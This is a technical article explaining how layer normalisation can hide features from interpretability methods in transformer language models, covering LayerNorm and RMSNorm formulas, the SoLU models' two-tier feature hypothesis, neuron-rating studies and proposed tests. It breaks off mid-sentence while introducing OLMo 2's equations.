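# How layer normalisation can hide features from interpretability methods

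## What layer normalisation does to small and large activations

Layer normalisation rescales a vector of activations, the numbers a neural network computes for a given input, to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed it in *Layer Normalization* to shorten training, and modern large language models contain either their version or a close variant. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's outputs from its internal workings, often start by looking for large activations. But rescaling can turn a faint pattern into a strong one, so a researcher who looks only at the values before rescaling may dismiss as noise a pattern that the output depends on. Researchers first described this problem in language models with an activation function called SoLU, where they found features in weak activations.

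### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and use an embedding matrix to turn each token into a vector. The model's layers then update this vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

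In the MLP, one matrix maps the residual stream to a longer vector (typically four times as long), a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream's width. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. The second matrix holds a fixed output vector $w$ for each neuron, so a neuron with activation $a$ adds $aw$ to the residual stream. Researchers often measure what a neuron does by ablation, replacing its activation with zero or with its average and observing how the output changes.

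Interpretability researchers hope to find features in these vectors, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a passage. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that the length of the vector's projection onto this direction gives the feature's strength. The direction need not line up with any single coordinate or neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The residual stream is even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A feature may therefore be spread across many coordinates, with a small value in each.

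### The formulas, and where they apply

For a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, LayerNorm first computes the mean and the variance of the coordinates:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (x_i - \mu)^2$$

It then returns

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i$$

Training sets the gain $g_i$ and the bias $b_i$, which then stay the same for every input. The divisor, the square root, varies with the input. Ba and colleagues note that all the units in a layer share the same normalisation terms, which differ between cases. In a transformer, this means each token has its own divisor at each normalisation layer. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) gives its default value in the PyTorch software library as 0.00001.

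Batch normalisation, an older method, is much easier to analyse than LayerNorm. After training, it uses a fixed mean and variance, so it is a fixed linear operation that analysts can fold into the neighbouring weights. They can't do the same with LayerNorm's division, because the divisor depends on the vector being divided.

The common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction of the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that rescaling, rather than centring, accounts for LayerNorm's success. With the $\epsilon$ that implementations add, their formula is

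$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number when the coordinates average zero. The Llama models use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm.

In pre-LN, the standard modern arrangement, a normalisation layer comes before every attention layer and every MLP, and one more comes just before the unembedding. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, write each step as $x + \mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$. Each module receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream, but the stream itself is not normalised, so it can grow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the vectors became longer with depth, by amounts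 that varied widely between models.

Some transformers normalise at other points. The original transformer normalised the sum of the residual stream and the module's output. Gemma 2 normalises both the module's input and its output, a design Kim and colleagues call Peri-LN.

### Scale invariance and its limit

The vector (3, 1, -1, -3) has a mean of 0, a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. With every gain at 1 and every bias at 0, LayerNorm returns about (1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34). Multiplying the vector by 0.01 gives (0.03, 0.01, -0.01, -0.03). The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the output is again about (1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34). The same is true for any positive multiplier, so computations that use only this output can't distinguish the large vector from the small one.

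The cancellation is exact only if $\epsilon$ is zero. Otherwise the output falls short of its full size by the factor $\sqrt{\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)}$, which is close to 1 while the variance is much larger than $\epsilon$ and drops towards 0 once the variance is much smaller. For the example vector, with $\epsilon$ at 0.00001:

| Multiplier | First entry before | Variance | First entry after |
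|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 1.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000005 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.00000005 | 0.09 |

Layer normalisation can scale up a vector that is much smaller than others to a similar size, provided its variance is well above $\epsilon$. If the variance is far below $\epsilon$, the vector stays small after normalisation.

Whether a real network gets near the floor depends on how its builders set it up. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, considered a stream 2,048 coordinates wide at the start of training. With a standard choice of starting weights, the mean square of the coordinates is about 0.0005, well above the usual $\epsilon$. With a much smaller choice, it is about 0.0000002, so $\epsilon$ almost entirely determines the divisor. When they cut $\epsilon$ to a trillionth in models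 with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss (the model's prediction error) fell by about 0.038 for the small starting weights but only about 0.001 for the standard ones. For ordinary trained models, Riechers expects most vectors to come out very near full size, and the growth of the stream with depth supports this. An analyst can usually ignore $\epsilon$, but it is easy to compare it with the measured variance first.

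### Small before, large after

The claim that normalisation makes small things large can mean two different things, and they have different causes.

Layer normalisation can change which of two tokens appears to express a feature more strongly. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on a token whose divisor is 10, and strength 0.5 on a token whose divisor is 0.25. Before normalisation, the feature is four times stronger on the first token. After normalisation, its strengths are 0.2 and 2, so it is stronger on the second. Dividing by 0.25 enlarges everything in the second token's vector by the same factor, including noise. An analyst who collects only tokens whose raw activation exceeds some threshold can miss tokens like the second.

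How often this happens depends on how much the divisors vary. Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation cut the standard deviation of vector lengths by factors of 10 to 100, depending on the model. This shows that the lengths vary in absolute terms, but hiding depends on how much they vary relative to the typical length. The drop overstates the case for hiding because part of it comes from the vectors becoming shorter on average. A few outlier dimensions, which have extremely large values, can also determine the divisor for all the other dimensions.

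Comparisons across layers have the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that the variance of the residual stream in a 1.5-billion-parameter pre-LN model came to grow roughly exponentially with depth over the course of training. An addition of fixed size to the stream therefore makes up a smaller share of a late layer's input than of an early layer's.

"Small" and "large" can also compare features within a single token, and division doesn't change their relative sizes. Every coordinate is divided by the same positive number, so if one feature has strength 6 and another has strength 2, the ratio is still three to one afterwards. The weaker feature can overtake the stronger only through mean subtraction or the learned gain (the bias can shift the outputs too, but by the same amount whatever the input).

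Unequal gains can change the order of coordinates by absolute size. With gains of (1, 5, 1, 1), the example vector becomes about (1.34, 2.24, -0.45, -1.34), and its second coordinate is now the largest. Subtracting the mean can also change the order. The vector (10, 9, 9, 4) has mean 8, so subtraction gives (2, 1, 1, -4), and the smallest coordinate becomes the largest in absolute size. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so it would have kept the original order.

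Trained models have unequal gains. *LayerRoPE* (2026) plots them for LLaMA-2 7B, a model with RMSNorm. Almost all coordinates follow a common curve from layer to layer, but about 1% depart from it widely, and some have a gain near zero in every layer. A gain near zero shrinks a coordinate to almost nothing, however large it was, so smaller coordinates then outrank it. Large gains don't necessarily change the ranking. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of extreme activations during low-precision training, reports that gains tend to increase with depth and often reach about 100 in models with ordinary softmax attention, but a gain of 100 on every coordinate would leave the ranking the same. In the models that *Outlier Suppression* (2022) examines, the large gains fall on the same coordinates as the large activations, so they widen an existing gap rather than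 amplify small activations. All three papers measured individual coordinates, and the effect on a feature direction that spans hundreds of coordinates will be some average of their gains.

Subtracting the mean probably matters less. It removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and Gupta and colleagues found that this component was almost zero on average in all seven of their models. They averaged over a million tokens, so it could still be large for particular tokens.

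A direction with small activations can also matter in a network without normalisation. If one coordinate is 10 and another is 0.1, and the next matrix multiplies them by 0.01 and 50 respectively, their contributions are 0.1 and 5. The size of an activation is therefore a poor measure of its effect if you ignore the weights that act on it.

### Folding the gain into the next matrix

A gain of 5 followed by a weight of 1 has exactly the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 5. Analysts use this to get rid of the gain altogether. Write $\hat{x}$ for the vector after centring and division, and let the layer that follows have weight matrix $W$ and bias $c$. Then

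$$W(g \odot \hat{x} + b) + c = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat{x} + (Wb + c)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. One stores $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ as the new weight matrix and $Wb + c$ as the new bias, and the network computes the same function as before.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, conclude from this identity that gains add nothing to what a pre-LN model can express. Gains do help the model learn, though. Training a 0.12-billion-parameter Llama model without gains raised its final loss by about 0.028, or by about 0.015 with a retuned learning rate. Because gains help only during training, folding them is safe once the model is trained.

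It does need a linear map immediately after the normalisation. Gemma 3's output normalisations have none, since their result goes straight into the residual stream, and their gain directly sets the size of what the module adds. In such a model, an MLP whose neurons all fire weakly on some token can still add a vector of roughly normal size.

The weights can also absorb the mean subtraction. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) show this in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* by adjusting the upstream matrices so that each column sums to zero. Every vector those matrices add to the stream then already has mean zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the predictions. A nonlinear function directly before the normalisation generally prevents this.

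After both steps, only the division is left. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weighting of the paths through the network, with one number per token, and acknowledge that this makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare. Many analyses also use a frozen divisor, one held at its measured value, which makes the whole step linear. This ignores the derivative of the normalisation, that is, how the divisor would change if an activation changed.

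Software can catch an analyst out here. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability work, used to fold the gains whenever it loaded a model. The release that Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced in April keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding. The library's documentation page, *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, warns that original weights give wrong results for direct logit attribution, the method that credits a component with the logits its own output produces while the final divisor stays fixed. The reason is visible in the formula for a single neuron. If $s$ is the final divisor and $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for a possible next token $t$, a neuron with activation $a$ and output vector $w$ contributes

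$$\frac{a}{s}\; u_t^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,w$$

to the logit of $t$, once $w$ has had its mean removed in a LayerNorm model. Anyone who ranks neurons by activation size is ranking them by $a$ and leaving out every other term. Such a ranking can pass over a weakly active neuron on a token with a small divisor, or one whose output vector the gain and the unembedding amplify, even where that neuron moves the logits more than those at the top of the list.

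## The SoLU language models: features recovered from weak activations

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to build language models whose neurons people could interpret. They gave the MLP layers a new activation function, SoLU (softmax linear unit), which shrinks activity that is spread over many neurons. The models performed poorly until the researchers added a LayerNorm straight after SoLU. They came to suspect that this LayerNorm was enlarging the activity that SoLU had shrunk, so that features an analyst could no longer see still affected the output.

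### Encouraging one feature per neuron

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons, and an analyst can try to separate the overlapping features after training. Elhage and colleagues instead tried to train models with less superposition.

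Transformers often use an activation function called GELU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so GELU passes large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It acts on each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, which turns a whole vector into positive shares that add up to one:

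$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of values that enter the activation function, one for each neuron. Each neuron's activation now depends on all the others, because the shares must add up to 1. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), so a ratio of 4 to 1 between strong and weak neurons grows to about 80 to 1.

The competition between neurons favours features that have a neuron to themselves. SoLU shrinks the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) only slightly, to about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. It therefore greatly weakens a feature spread over many neurons, which creates pressure during training to move the feature onto one neuron.

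In preliminary experiments, using SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this loss, because a model that needs its features to share neurons will have fewer usable features if sharing is penalised.

### The extra LayerNorm

The researchers recovered the loss with one more normalisation:

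$$f(x) = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))$$

The researchers added the extra layer normalisation because they thought it might fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. The SoLU models ranged from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The two kinds of model also performed similarly on standard tests. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but neither kind was consistently better across the tests.

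Unlike the usual normalisation layers, this one acts inside the MLP, between the neurons and the matrix that holds their output vectors. The model therefore multiplies each neuron's output vector by the neuron's activation after normalisation, whereas Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activation before normalisation.

The difference is easy to see with four neurons, taking every gain as 1, every bias as 0 and $\epsilon$ as negligible:

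| Input to SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (1, -1, 1, -1) |
| (1, -1, 1, -1) | (0.44, -0.06, 0.44, -0.06) | (1, -1, 1, -1) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

After SoLU, the largest entry for (4, 0, 0, 0) is almost nine times the largest entry for (1, -1, 1, -1). After LayerNorm, the largest entries are 1.73 and 1, and the two full vectors have the same length. An analyst who compares the SoLU values in the second and third rows sees a strong response of 1.91 in one and a weak response of 0.44 in the other, but the rest of the network receives exactly the same vector in both cases.

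The last row is the paper's own example of a spread-out vector that SoLU suppresses. LayerNorm would not restore it, because all four entries equal their mean and subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. (RMSNorm would return four ones.) But a real feature spread over a layer would almost certainly have unequal values, and LayerNorm can rescale the differences between them.

### The part of SoLU that the model never sees

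LayerNorm's indifference to scale makes half of the softmax irrelevant to the model's output. Write $Z$ for the softmax's denominator, $\sum_j e^{x_j}$. It is a single positive number for each token, and LayerNorm cancels any positive multiplier, so

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)\big) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \odot e^{x}}{Z}\right) = \mathrm{LN}\big(x \odot e^{x}\big)$$

A model that used $x \odot e^x$ without dividing by $Z$ would compute the same function. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could even train such a model and switch it to SoLU afterwards. The switch would change every neuron activation an analyst looks at while keeping the model's predictions the same, apart from differences in numerical precision.

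SoLU suppresses activity in two ways, and LayerNorm undoes one of them. The exponential widens the gap between strong and weak neurons on the same token, from 4 to 1 up to 80 to 1 in the example above, and this effect remains after normalisation. Dividing by $Z$ keeps that ratio the same but shrinks the whole vector when no neuron stands out, and LayerNorm reverses the shrinking. Leaving aside the mean and the gains, the values before normalisation are therefore a reasonable guide to which neurons are strongest on a given token. They are a poor guide to which tokens a given neuron affects most, because $Z$ differs from token to token. This matters because researchers usually interpret a neuron by ranking tokens by its activation and reading the ones at the top.

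The identity also assumes that $\epsilon$ is negligible, which is less safe here than in the residual stream. Take a layer of 2,048 neurons in which half the inputs to SoLU are 1 and half are -1. The softmax is spread across all 2,048 neurons, so the variance of SoLU's output is only about 0.0000002. With PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, LayerNorm would restore this vector to only about 15% of full size, so some of the suppression would be real. How much is real in a given model depends on the width of the layer, the spread of the inputs and the value of $\epsilon$. In the larger models, the softmax and LayerNorm each act on separate blocks of neurons so that several processors can share the work, which gives each token several divisors in one layer. In informal experiments, the researchers saw no substantial effect of this on performance or interpretability.

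Width also affects how easily an analyst can spot a feature after normalisation. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, LayerNorm turns a vector with a single active neuron into one with an entry of about 45 and the rest near zero. It turns an even mixture of high and low values into entries of 1 and -1. The two normalised vectors have the same length, so they can have equally large effects on the residual stream, but no single neuron stands out in the second. An analyst who only switched to measuring activations after the LayerNorm instead of before it could still overlook the second vector.

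### The ratings of 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the authors rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text passages containing tokens on which it fired strongly, with the activations marked in shades of red. They took one or two minutes per neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

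They rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, which brought the total to 660.

| Model | Share of neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
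| SoLU, 64 layers | 42% |
| Extra LayerNorm only, 16 layers | about halfway between ordinary and SoLU |

Across the four smaller sizes, the gap is based on 240 neurons of each kind and is far too large to be chance. At 64 layers, the counts are about 25 neurons and 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. They suggested that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about very deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

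The control with LayerNorm alone is the most direct evidence about hiding, and also the least certain. Taken at face value, adding a LayerNorm after an ordinary activation function produces about half the gain in interpretability. But the sampling error on 60 neurons is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share of interpretable neurons could be close to that of either of the other two models. A higher rating also wouldn't necessarily mean that the neurons are cleaner. With a LayerNorm after the neurons, the model can keep activations small on some tokens and still use them, and the raters never see small activations.

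The placement of normalisation also correlates with differences between neurons in other language models. In the OPT family, the model with 350 million parameters applies LayerNorm after its attention and MLP blocks, while the others apply it before. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found dead neurons (ones that never activate) in the other models but none in this one. It also found that many neurons in the other models respond to only a few short sequences of tokens, whereas this model has no such neurons. The paper compared existing models, so other differences in how they were built might also contribute.

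Small activations may have affected the SoLU ratings. One of the three raters found a larger gap than the other two, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. When the researchers discussed the ratings afterwards, this rater seemed stricter and less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations in the values shown to raters, so a strict rater would find more to object to in an ordinary model. Part of SoLU's advantage in these ratings could therefore come from the division by $Z$, which doesn't affect what the model computes.

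Some of the neurons do look interpretable by a test that doesn't depend on the ratings. In the one-layer model, the researchers found a neuron that fires on base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits. Multiplying its output vector by the unembedding shows that it raises the logits of tokens that look like pieces of mixed-case strings and lowers those of common English words. In larger models they found neurons for the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. They had made almost no progress with early-layer neurons in ordinary models. So SoLU probably did put some features on single neurons, though doubt remains about the features it didn't put there.

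### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models have something like two tiers of features. Features in the first tier line up with neurons, and when one is present it dominates the layer's activations. Features in the second tier are spread over many neurons, and SoLU makes their activations small. They have a large effect only on tokens where no neuron-aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm then divides by a small number, which scales up all the activations.

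The hypothesis predicts that a neuron that looks clean before the LayerNorm should look more mixed after it, especially outside its strongest activations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the word "left", where the divisor is 0.5, and 0.05 on some unrelated word, where the divisor is 0.02. LayerNorm raises the second activation from 2.5% of the first to over 60% (ignoring the subtraction of the mean).

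The researchers looked for this by collecting examples across a range of activation levels. For a variety of neurons that had seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that many more examples didn't fit the supposed feature after LayerNorm than before it. To measure this more objectively, one of them took a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and judged by hand whether each of about a thousand examples fitted. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The person judging knew which examples came from which set, and the researchers warn that this could have biased the result, though they thought the effect too striking to be false.

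The study provides good evidence that the divisor moves unrelated tokens up a neuron's ranking, but weaker evidence on whether the model uses the enlarged activity on those tokens. That activity could be noise or features, since either would produce the same mixture of unrelated examples. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to remove the enlarged activity and check whether predictions got worse.

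*Softmax Linear Units* gives indirect evidence that the models need the hidden activity. Suppressing spread-out activity hurt the models' performance, and adding a LayerNorm that could restore that activity also restored performance. The paper describes this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for preferring superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

The argument's weak point is that the extra LayerNorm has several effects at once. It may also have made training easier, as the researchers originally hoped, and they claim only that superposition explains at least part of the improvement. One way to separate the two explanations would be to train a model with a fixed multiplier in place of the LayerNorm. This would correct the overall scale but leave spread-out vectors smaller than concentrated ones. If performance still recovered, the case that the LayerNorm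 helps by amplifying features hidden in weak activations would be much weaker.

Elhage and colleagues still judged SoLU an improvement, because they understood many more features than before. But they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily miss the second tier and believe they understood the whole layer.

### Doubts about looking at the strongest activations

After publication, the researchers added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their way of rating neurons. The strongest examples show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that a neuron that passed this test would usually have a single meaning at other levels too, but further experiments made them less confident of this, at least for models designed to make strong activations clean. They no longer consider the measure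 a good guide for choosing between architectures.

The two-tier hypothesis suggests why the measure would fail here. SoLU favours large activations on single neurons, and the raters looked only at large activations. A design that moved all the confusing activity into small values would therefore score well, even if the model relied on that activity as much as before.

Other work on SoLU models has the same limitation. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes an automatic way to summarise what a neuron responds to. It tested this method on a SoLU model using a resource that lists the 20 examples that activate each neuron most. By the arithmetic above, a hidden feature is least likely to show up in those examples.

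Anthropic's researchers later gave up on designing architectures to prevent polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues report training models with increasingly sparse activations, down to a single active neuron at a time. Having only one active neuron rules out superposition, since no combination of neurons can carry a feature, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

They explain this with a toy model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Even if LayerNorm had not undone SoLU's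 effect, training to predict the next token would therefore still have favoured some polysemantic neurons.

Ordinary neurons may also be a better basis for interpretability than researchers assumed in 2022. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, the tool that Bricken and colleagues turned to. This result is about how few units an explanation needs, so some features could still be too faint to notice.

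### Problem 4.39 and a test on a one-layer model

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, later made small SoLU models available in TransformerLens. In 2023 he published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, and problem 4.39 asks for evidence, in the one-layer model, that LayerNorm smuggles features through. In his version of the hypothesis, the model "smears" a feature across many dimensions, its output is very small, and LayerNorm scales it up. He suggested three places to start:

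- measure how much LayerNorm's scale factor varies between tokens and inputs;
- look for tokens where a neuron has a low activation before LayerNorm but a high direct logit attribution;
- look for tokens where the MLP as a whole has a high direct logit attribution but no single neuron does.

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried all three during a hackathon and reported the results in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023). They warn that they worked quickly, had not checked the results carefully and may have made errors in the paper.

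The first experiment measured the scale factor, which is one over the standard deviation of LayerNorm's input. The scale factor grew roughly logarithmically with the number of tokens, both for sentences written by ChatGPT and for prompts that repeated the word "ice". For random words, it peaked at around 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25. The scale factor therefore varies with the input, as the hypothesis requires, but it would do so in almost any network, and the experiment didn't connect the variation to any feature.

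In the second experiment, the researchers looked for neurons with weak activations but strong effects on the loss. At each position in a set of prompts, they took the lowest 10% of activations before LayerNorm. They then reran the model, ablated the corresponding values after LayerNorm and recorded how much the loss changed. Weak neurons with large effects would have formed a visible cluster on a plot of activation against change in loss. No cluster appeared, either for the lowest 10% or when the researchers repeated the test with all the activations.

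They then looked for tokens on which the MLP mattered but no neuron stood out. They scored each position by dividing the rise in loss when they ablated it by the gap between its largest and mean activations. A high score means an important position with no dominant neuron. If LayerNorm rescues spread-out features, it should enlarge activations at these positions more than at others. The researchers compared the mean value before and after LayerNorm, and found no difference between these positions and random ones. They also plotted the MLP's direct logit attribution for different tokens, looking for tokens with a high total but no single neuron with a high value. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence for smearing and that the question remained unresolved.

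The comparison of means probably couldn't have found the effect. LayerNorm sets the mean of the coordinates to zero before it applies the gain and bias, whatever the divisor. If the researchers averaged over neurons in the ordinary way, as their description suggests, the ratio is almost no evidence of how much LayerNorm enlarged the vector. The result is also odd. SoLU's negative outputs are usually tiny, so a position where the largest activation is barely above the mean will nearly always have a small standard deviation. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so it should enlarge such positions more than others. Comparing standard deviations, or reporting the divisors, would have been a better test.

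The second experiment has a different weakness, which is that it ablated neurons one at a time. Suppose a hidden feature raises the correct token's logit by 2 through 100 neurons, each of which contributes 0.02. Ablating one neuron lowers the logit by 0.02 and raises the loss by at most that much (setting aside small changes in the final divisor), which would be too little to notice on a plot of thousands of activations. Ablating all 100 lowers the logit by 2, which cuts the odds of the correct token by a factor of about 7. Under the smearing hypothesis, features are spread over many neurons, so ablating one neuron at a time should have very little effect. The null result is instead evidence against the idea that a few faint neurons have large effects of their own.

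Researchers have since avoided this problem in 2026 models without SoLU by removing all the weak activations at once. But this removes every hidden feature along with the noise, so it can't show what any one of them represents.

There seems to have been little follow-up. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a community tracker for Nanda's list, has nothing under "existing work" for problem 4.39, but the tracker is incomplete, since it leaves out the hackathon study. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) repeats the SoLU result and the warning that such changes can hide features. The only direct support for the smuggling idea is still one informal study by the people who proposed it.

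### What a test of whole directions would need

A better test would start from a direction across many neurons. Most of its steps could follow the method of Bricken and colleagues, although their network used ordinary ReLU neurons (ReLU sets negative values to zero) instead of SoLU. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. One of these directions responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

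The same feature is almost invisible in individual neurons. At least 27 of the 512 neurons have a substantial weight in its direction, and the three largest weights are negative, so some neurons become less active when the feature is present. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and just one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron that best matched the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. But when the researchers removed the whole direction, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, an effect they would probably have missed by ablating one neuron at a time.

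Finding such a feature in a SoLU model would not confirm smuggling, because superposition doesn't require a normalisation layer, and this feature existed in a network without the extra LayerNorm. The two-tier hypothesis also claims that the feature's activation is small after SoLU and that the model depends on LayerNorm to amplify it.

Where the autoencoder is trained would affect what it could find. Autoencoders of this kind are trained to minimise squared error, so large vectors have the most influence on what they learn. In the four-neuron example, the squared length of the vector from (4, 0, 0, 0) is about 36 times that of the vector from (1, -1, 1, -1) before normalisation, and the two are equal afterwards. Training on the values before LayerNorm would therefore give little weight to the faint features, and might lead to the same mistake the analyst made. The values after LayerNorm are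 the better choice, and they are also the values that the output matrix receives.

Suppose the autoencoder finds a direction $d$ of length 1, and write $\hat y$ for the normalised activations. The experimenter can remove the feature from a token by computing

$$\hat y' = \hat y - (d^{\top}\hat y)\,d$$

and running the rest of the model. If the feature is real and the model uses it, predictions should get worse on tokens where the feature is present and stay about the same elsewhere. Removing random directions by the same amount would provide a comparison, to rule out damage that any change of that size would cause.

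The next step would test the role of the LayerNorm. Let $s$ be the divisor on a token with the hidden feature, and $s_0$ a typical divisor on tokens where a neuron-aligned feature is strong. The experimenter can give the hidden feature the strength it would have had with the larger divisor, and leave everything else on the token alone:

$$\hat y' = \hat y - \left(1 - \frac{s}{s_0}\right)(d^{\top}\hat y)\,d$$

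With $s$ at 0.02 and $s_0$ at 0.5, this leaves 4% of the feature. If predictions then get about as bad as they did when the feature was removed, the model relies on the small divisor to make the feature strong enough to use. If they hardly change, the model can use the feature without the enlargement. A feature for which $s$ and $s_0$ are about equal was not hidden in this way, even if it is spread over many neurons.

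Small models are enough for this. TransformerLens includes pairs of SoLU and GELU models with one to four layers. The two models in each pair were trained from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a sparse autoencoder for a one-layer GELU model, and someone could train another on its SoLU counterpart. The GELU model would then be a baseline for how far features spread over neurons when nothing suppresses them.

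A cruder test would be to remove the extra LayerNorm from a trained SoLU model, then train it further so that the other weights can adapt. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes a similar procedure for the ordinary normalisation layers of GPT-2. If the model kept both its performance and its faint SoLU activations, that would show it did not need a different divisor for each token to use them. A lasting drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because the further training might have failed to find a good set of weights.

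## Weak neuron activations in current open models

SoLU never came into wide use, but several current open models also normalise the neurons' activations, or the whole layer's output, before adding the result to the residual stream. A layer with weak activations can therefore still have its usual effect. In November 2026, two groups tested whether models actually keep anything important in weak activations by switching off most of a model's neurons on every token. Predictions got only slightly worse on average, though reasoning suffered in at least one model.

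### Models that normalise a layer's output

The Llama models use pre-LN, which normalises only a layer's input. Google's Gemma 3 normalises the output too: the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists RMSNorm as "post-norm and pre-norm". The OLMo 2 models normalise only the output. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the equations:

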